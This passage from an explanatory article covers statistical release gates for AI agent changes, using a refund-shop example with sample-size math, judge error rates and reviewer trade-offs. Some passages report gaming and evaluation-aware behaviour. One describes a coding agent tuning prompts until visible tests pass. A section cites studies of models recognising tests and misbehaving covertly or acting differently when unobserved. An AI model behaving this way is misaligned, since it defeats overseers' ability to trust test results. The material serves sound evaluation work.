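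Some of the test cases should stay hidden from whoever writes the change. This is harder for the shop than for a medical company if a coding agent writes the shop's prompts, because the agent may be able to read every test case in the repository and adjust the wording until they all pass. The shop could store a separate set of test cases where the agent can't read them and use it only for the final check.

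Any change to the plan itself should go back to the reviewers, as should a change to the shop's policy for Claude Approvals. The FDA expects a maker to file a new submission in most cases when it wants to change its plan.

Writing a plan also takes time, so it makes sense only for changes a team makes often. If the shop's staff spend 20 hours on the plan and its tests, and each review would have taken half an hour, the plan saves time only after 40 changes.

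## How much testing can replace a reviewer

The refund shop's change plan lets a reworded reply ship once tests show that refund decisions haven't become much worse. The number of test cases needed depends on how small a decline the shop wants to detect, how often it will tolerate a wrong pass or fail, and whether it tests the old and new versions on the same cases.

### Cases needed to detect a small fall

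Suppose the agent handles 60% of a set of difficult requests correctly and an edit lowers the true rate to 57%. That is about as large as the 3% drop that Anthropic linked to Claude Code's length limit. The shop wants its gate to block such an edit 80% of the time (the test's power) and to block a harmless edit only 5% of the time. The 5% error rate is one-sided because the shop has no reason to block improvements.

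If each version runs on its own random set of *n* cases, both scores vary by chance. A success rate *p* measured on *n* cases has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the variance of the difference between two independent scores is the sum of their variances:

(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / *n* = 0.4851 / *n*

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. An edit with no effect will show a fall of more than 1.645 standard errors 5% of the time, so the gate blocks anything beyond that point. For a true fall to land beyond it 80% of the time, the fall has to be another 0.842 standard errors larger. Three points must therefore equal 2.487 standard errors, which gives the formula in *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for regression-testing agents:

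*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.4851 / 0.03² ≈ 3,330 cases per version

The shop needs far fewer cases if both versions run the same ones. A hard request is then hard for both, so its difficulty mostly cancels out, and only the cases where the verdicts differ carry information. If 10% of verdicts differ, a three-point fall means that 6.5% of cases pass only under the old version and 3.5% pass only under the new one. The variance of the difference per case is 0.10 for an edit with no effect and 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.0991 for the harmful one. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, apply the resulting formula to canary releases:

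*n* = (1.645 × √0.10 + 0.842 × √0.0991)² / 0.03² ≈ 685 cases

About 68 of the 685 verdicts would differ. A harmless edit should do worse on about half of those, and the gate would block an edit that did worse on 42 or more. This is the one-sided McNemar test, which *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses to check whether a cheaper way of running a model has made it worse.

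| True fall | Separate cases, per version | Same cases, 10% of verdicts differ | Same cases, 20% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 55% | 1,200 | 250 | 490 |
| 60% to 57% | 3,330 | 685 | 1,370 |
| 60% to 59% | 29,800 | 6,200 | 12,400 |

Detecting a drop in performance one third as large takes about nine times as many cases. A starter suite of 20 to 50 cases can therefore catch a very large drop but not a slow decline.

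The 10% figure comes from comparing models with optimised versions of themselves. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 such comparisons and found that a median of 12% of verdicts changed, with the middle half between 6.4% and 22.5%. Switching to a different model would probably change more. Singh also found 145 comparisons in which the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of them the models got different items right. An edit to the refund agent could fix 20 late-parcel cases and break 20 fraud cases without changing the score, so someone should read the cases that changed.

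Pairing doesn't reduce the number of cases a test needs if success on each case is mostly luck. If the old version had a 60% chance of passing each case and the new one 57%, their verdicts would differ in about 49% of cases, and a paired test would need as many cases as an unpaired one. Running each case several times and comparing the averages helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that randomness between runs usually adds more noise than the choice of cases. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), running 198 questions ten times each instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5.

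A test needs even more cases when the cases are related. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled after accounting for groups of questions about the same passage. A test with that much overlap needs about nine times as many questions to match the precision of a test with unrelated questions.

### What a run without failures supports

Some harms matter even when they are too rare to noticeably change an average. If an agent wrongly pays a refund with probability *p*, the chance of no wrongful refund in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if *n* trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

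A run of 3,000 trials without a failure supports the claim that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 trials, while a run of 50 supports only "less than 6%". If one trial fails, the 1-in-1,000 claim requires about 4,700 trials in total.

The claim's usefulness to the shop depends on which requests the shop tested. On the earlier figures, 300 of its 10,000 daily conversations include a request that the policy forbids. If all 3,000 trials used forbidden requests, the shop could expect at most 0.3 wrongful refunds a day, or about two a week. If it drew the trials at random from all conversations, only about 90 would include a forbidden request, and the limit for those requests would be 3/90, or 3.3%, which allows up to ten wrongful refunds a day. Testing only forbidden requests therefore makes the limit about 33 times lower for the same number of trials.

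Running 30 cases 100 times each also produces 3,000 results, but they aren't 3,000 independent trials. They show only that the agent handles those 30 requests reliably. The shop still has a sample of just 30 requests, so the agent could mishandle as many as one kind of request in ten.

The inference doesn't hold if the test cases don't resemble real use. Suppose every customer in the stored cases asks once and accepts the answer, but perhaps 5% of real customers with a forbidden request keep arguing for a dozen messages, and the agent gives in to a fifth of them. The true failure rate is then 1%, ten times the limit that the clean run seemed to establish. More trials of the same kind would make the shop more confident in the wrong number. It would do better to sample its cases from recorded conversations, including long ones with angry customers.

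Drug researchers have the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. A program that compares payment records with the policy should miss very few wrongful refunds. If a model judge did the checking instead and caught only half of them, 3,000 trials with no detected failures would support an upper limit of 1 in 500 on the failure rate.

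### Harmful changes that ship each day

A gate with 80% power misses 20% of the harmful changes it is designed to detect. If a company makes 100 changes a day and 2% are harmful, the expected number that ships is:

100 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4 a day

At 100 changes a day, the gate would let through about two bad changes every five days, or 146 a year. At ten changes a day, it would let one through every 25 days. If coding agents raised the number to 1,000 changes a day, it would let through four a day. A miss rate that a small team hardly notices can therefore become a daily problem as the number of changes grows.

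The gate would also block about five of the 98 harmless changes and 1.6 harmful ones each day. Only about one in four blocked changes would be harmful, so engineers might start to assume that a block is a false alarm.

A moderate amount of extra testing lowers the miss rate. Raising the power from 80% to 95% takes about 1,200 paired cases instead of 685 and cuts the harmful changes that ship from 0.4 a day to 0.1. AgentAssay puts the cost of one trial between $0.01 and $1, so testing 100 changes a day on 1,200 cases each would cost between $1,200 and $120,000 a day. A company with expensive trials would have to test changes in batches or keep the large suite for riskier changes.

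These figures assume that the tests measure the harm. If a quarter of harmful changes have faults that no test covers, 0.5 harmful changes a day will ship however many cases the company runs. Including those with covered faults that the tests miss, the total is 0.8 a day at 80% power and almost 0.6 at 95%. At that point, a new kind of test or a person who looks for faults the tests don't cover would help more than another thousand cases.

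### Pass, fail or not enough evidence

AgentAssay calculates a 95% confidence interval for an agent's success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive". With only two verdicts, these uncertain results would have to be classed as passes or fails.

| Successful runs | 95% interval | Verdict at a threshold of 85% |
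|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 95% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 94% | Pass |

The agent succeeds 90% of the time in every row. Only the amount of evidence changes.

*AgentAssay* uses a weaker rule to compare two versions. It passes the new version if the test detects no significant fall and had enough power to detect one. If the test has 80% power to detect a three-point fall, a version with an observed fall of 1.9 points would pass because the fall just misses significance, although the true fall could be almost four points. The non-inferiority test in the shop's change plan avoids this problem. Singh recommends a similar test for compressed models, and found that none of 16 published claims of equivalence had set a margin in advance.

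The company also has to decide what to do after an inconclusive result. It can run more cases, but stopping as soon as the result looks good has the same problem as rerunning a failed test until it passes. A sequential test prevents this by setting stricter limits for stopping early. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100 to tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one, with error rates of 5% and 10%, while a sequential test needs about 54 on average.

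If the result is still unclear after the testing budget runs out, the company can keep the old version or ask a reviewer to decide. Sadeghian and colleagues' system for retraining simple prediction models takes the first approach, returning to the old model when the canary's evidence is too weak. But at their standard retraining cost, removing the canary and the rollback that depended on it improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams. Their models went out of date as the data changed, so delay probably did more harm than it would for most prompt edits. Sending unclear results to a person would let the company use its reviewers where the tests were least conclusive.

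### Patches that passed tests but not maintainers

The most direct comparison of automated tests with human reviewers is a study of code by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks from open-source projects. An automated grader runs tests to decide whether a proposed code change, called a patch, solves the task.

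METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects and had them review 296 patches that AI models had written for 95 of the tasks. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, and gave a reason. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all had passed an earlier review. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the grader. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

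Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which users might never notice. Others broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the problem, so the tests had missed real faults too. The grader rarely failed a good patch. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks, and only one task had a patch that should have passed. However, OpenAI has warned that tests written for one specific fix can reject other valid solutions.

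The study has several limits as evidence about release gates:

- The newest model in it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and later models may write patches that maintainers accept more often.
- The models got one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments.
- The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests.
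- With 47 human patches, the 68% could be off by about 13 points either way, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.
- A company's own test suite may be broader than the benchmark's.

The gap may therefore be a different size at another company or with a newer model. The result does show that "passes the tests" and "a maintainer would accept it" can be very different standards. It can't show which standard better predicts harm to users, because METR didn't deploy the patches and count the problems they caused.

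### Faults that model judges miss

The automated check for agents that talk to customers is often a model judge. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automated gate for a food-ordering agent with a thorough human review of the same test conversations. The gate caught two of the nine recurring faults that people found in one batch, and none of the 23 defects they confirmed in a larger batch of 100 conversations.

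Much of the failure came from how the company had connected the judge and the gate. The judge scored only the agent's understanding of the customer's intent, its brand voice and its personalisation. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. It filed 113 of those under brand voice because it had no better category. The gate did not use the judge's scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

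A better rubric, connected to the gate, would therefore have caught more. But the judge was also weaker at detecting faults that develop over several messages. It could detect a reply in the wrong language but often missed an item in the cart that the customer had not ordered. One test customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm the order anyway. Judging the agent's response requires comparing the allergy with what is in the cart. The same difficulty would arise with the refund agent if a customer changed their story halfway through.

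The study covers one company's agent, and the first result is compatible with a true catch rate from 6% to 55%. Other work also suggests that judges have trouble with long tasks. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that judges agreed well with people on simple checks of coding agents, such as which files they had read, but struggled to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions throughout a run. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges misclassified 9% to 24% of runs by agents that operate phones.

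Judges can also err by flagging faults that aren't there. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, judged the replies of agents with long-term memory. It missed only two of 177 unsafe replies but wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe ones. The main problem with using that judge as a gate would be the time people wasted on false alarms, rather than danger to users.

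A company that knows its judge's error rates can correct for them. If the judge flags a share *f* of replies, catches a share *s* of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share *a* of the good ones, the true share of bad replies is (*f* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*). For example, if the judge flags 5% of replies, with *s* at 60% and *a* at 2%, then 5.2% are bad. But *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that error rates measured on one agent can't in general be carried over to another. If an edit changed the agent's style so that the judge caught only 30% of bad replies, and it still flagged 5%, then 10.7% would be bad. The judge reduces the human work, but the company would still need people to label a fresh random sample from each substantially new version.

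### Agents that recognise a test

A clean run is also less informative if the agent behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 746 records from tests and real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest.

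Those models were answering a direct question, so the study doesn't show how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested during its work, or whether such reasoning changes its behaviour. The evidence on whether it changes behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test increased its covert misbehaviour. Because the experimenters changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence of a causal effect in that setting. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another study in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

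*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, contains mixed evidence on whether models act more safely when they suspect a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of its attempts at hazardous tasks when it suspected a test, compared with 39% when it didn't. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the more obviously artificial tasks may also have had more obvious hazards. In one case, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but then guessed that it was expected to do the task and poured the liquid.

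It would be sensible for the refund shop to make its tests look like ordinary work. It can copy real orders and replace the personal details, since a customer called "Test User 1" with order number 12345 would reveal the test. Replaying real conversations also helps. In OpenAI's simulated deployments, Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often as they did in live use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. The shop can also compare the rate of wrongful refunds in its tests with the rate in the canary. A large gap would mean that the tests were unrealistic or that the agent had recognised them, and in either case a clean test run would be poor evidence.

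### Whether matching the reviewer is enough

Human reviewers miss faults too, so it seems unreasonable to require an automated gate to catch every one. If the gate catches as many harmful changes as the reviewer does, a company could argue that removing the reviewer does no harm. To make that argument, the company needs to know how many harmful changes the reviewer catches.

There appears to be no published figure for how many faults people find when they review changes to agents. The closest to a human baseline for code is METR's 68%, the rate at which maintainers accepted work that others had already accepted. It shows that reviewers disagree about good patches, but it doesn't measure how often they stop bad ones. Zhang and colleagues treated human review as the correct answer, so their study can't count what reviewers missed.

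A company can measure its own baseline, but an observe-only trial can't reveal the faults that reviewers miss, so it also needs changes that it knows are harmful. The shop could mix 50 of these, taken from past incidents or written for the purpose, into the normal review queue and make sure none can merge. If reviewers stopped 30, their catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 72%. Running the gate on the same 50 would show which changes the gate and the reviewers each missed. The reviewers should know that such trials happen, but not which changes are planted.

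Most companies already use both the gate and a reviewer, so the effect of removing the reviewer depends on the reviewer's catch rate for harmful changes that have already passed the gate. Even a fair comparison that finds equal overall catch rates doesn't establish that rate. If each catches 60% of harmful changes and their errors are independent, removing the reviewer raises the share that gets through from 16% to 40%. If the reviewer catches only faults that the gate also catches, removing the reviewer lets no additional harmful changes through.

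In the example with 100 changes a day, about 93 harmless changes and 0.4 harmful ones pass the gate each day. Reviewing them all at 15 minutes each takes more than 23 hours, which costs about $2,300 at $100 an hour. A reviewer who stops half of the remaining harmful changes prevents one every five days, at nearly $12,000 each. One who stops a tenth prevents one every 25 days, at about $58,000 each. The first reviewer may be good value for changes to refund rules, but the second probably isn't, except where a single mistake could cost more than $58,000.

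An average catch rate also doesn't show which faults are missed. A reviewer who misses a random 20% of harmful changes has the same catch rate as a gate that misses only one type of fault, if that type makes up 20% of harmful changes. But if engineers make ten changes with that fault in a year, the reviewer will probably stop about eight, while the gate will pass all ten. The same customers may be harmed each time, and an author or a coding agent could learn which kind of edit always gets through. Human reviewers have shared blind spots too, so the trial with planted faults should cover many types.

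Errors in the same place do further damage if the company relies on the same judge after release, because a judge that can't detect a fault in testing won't detect it in live conversations or trigger a rollback. Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent could have kept adding unwanted items to carts while every quality score looked normal. Paddo's log of 51 follow-up reviews suggests that a model from another company can find some of the faults the first one misses. For refunds, the shop has an even more independent check, because its payment records show what the agent paid regardless of how any judge rated the conversation.
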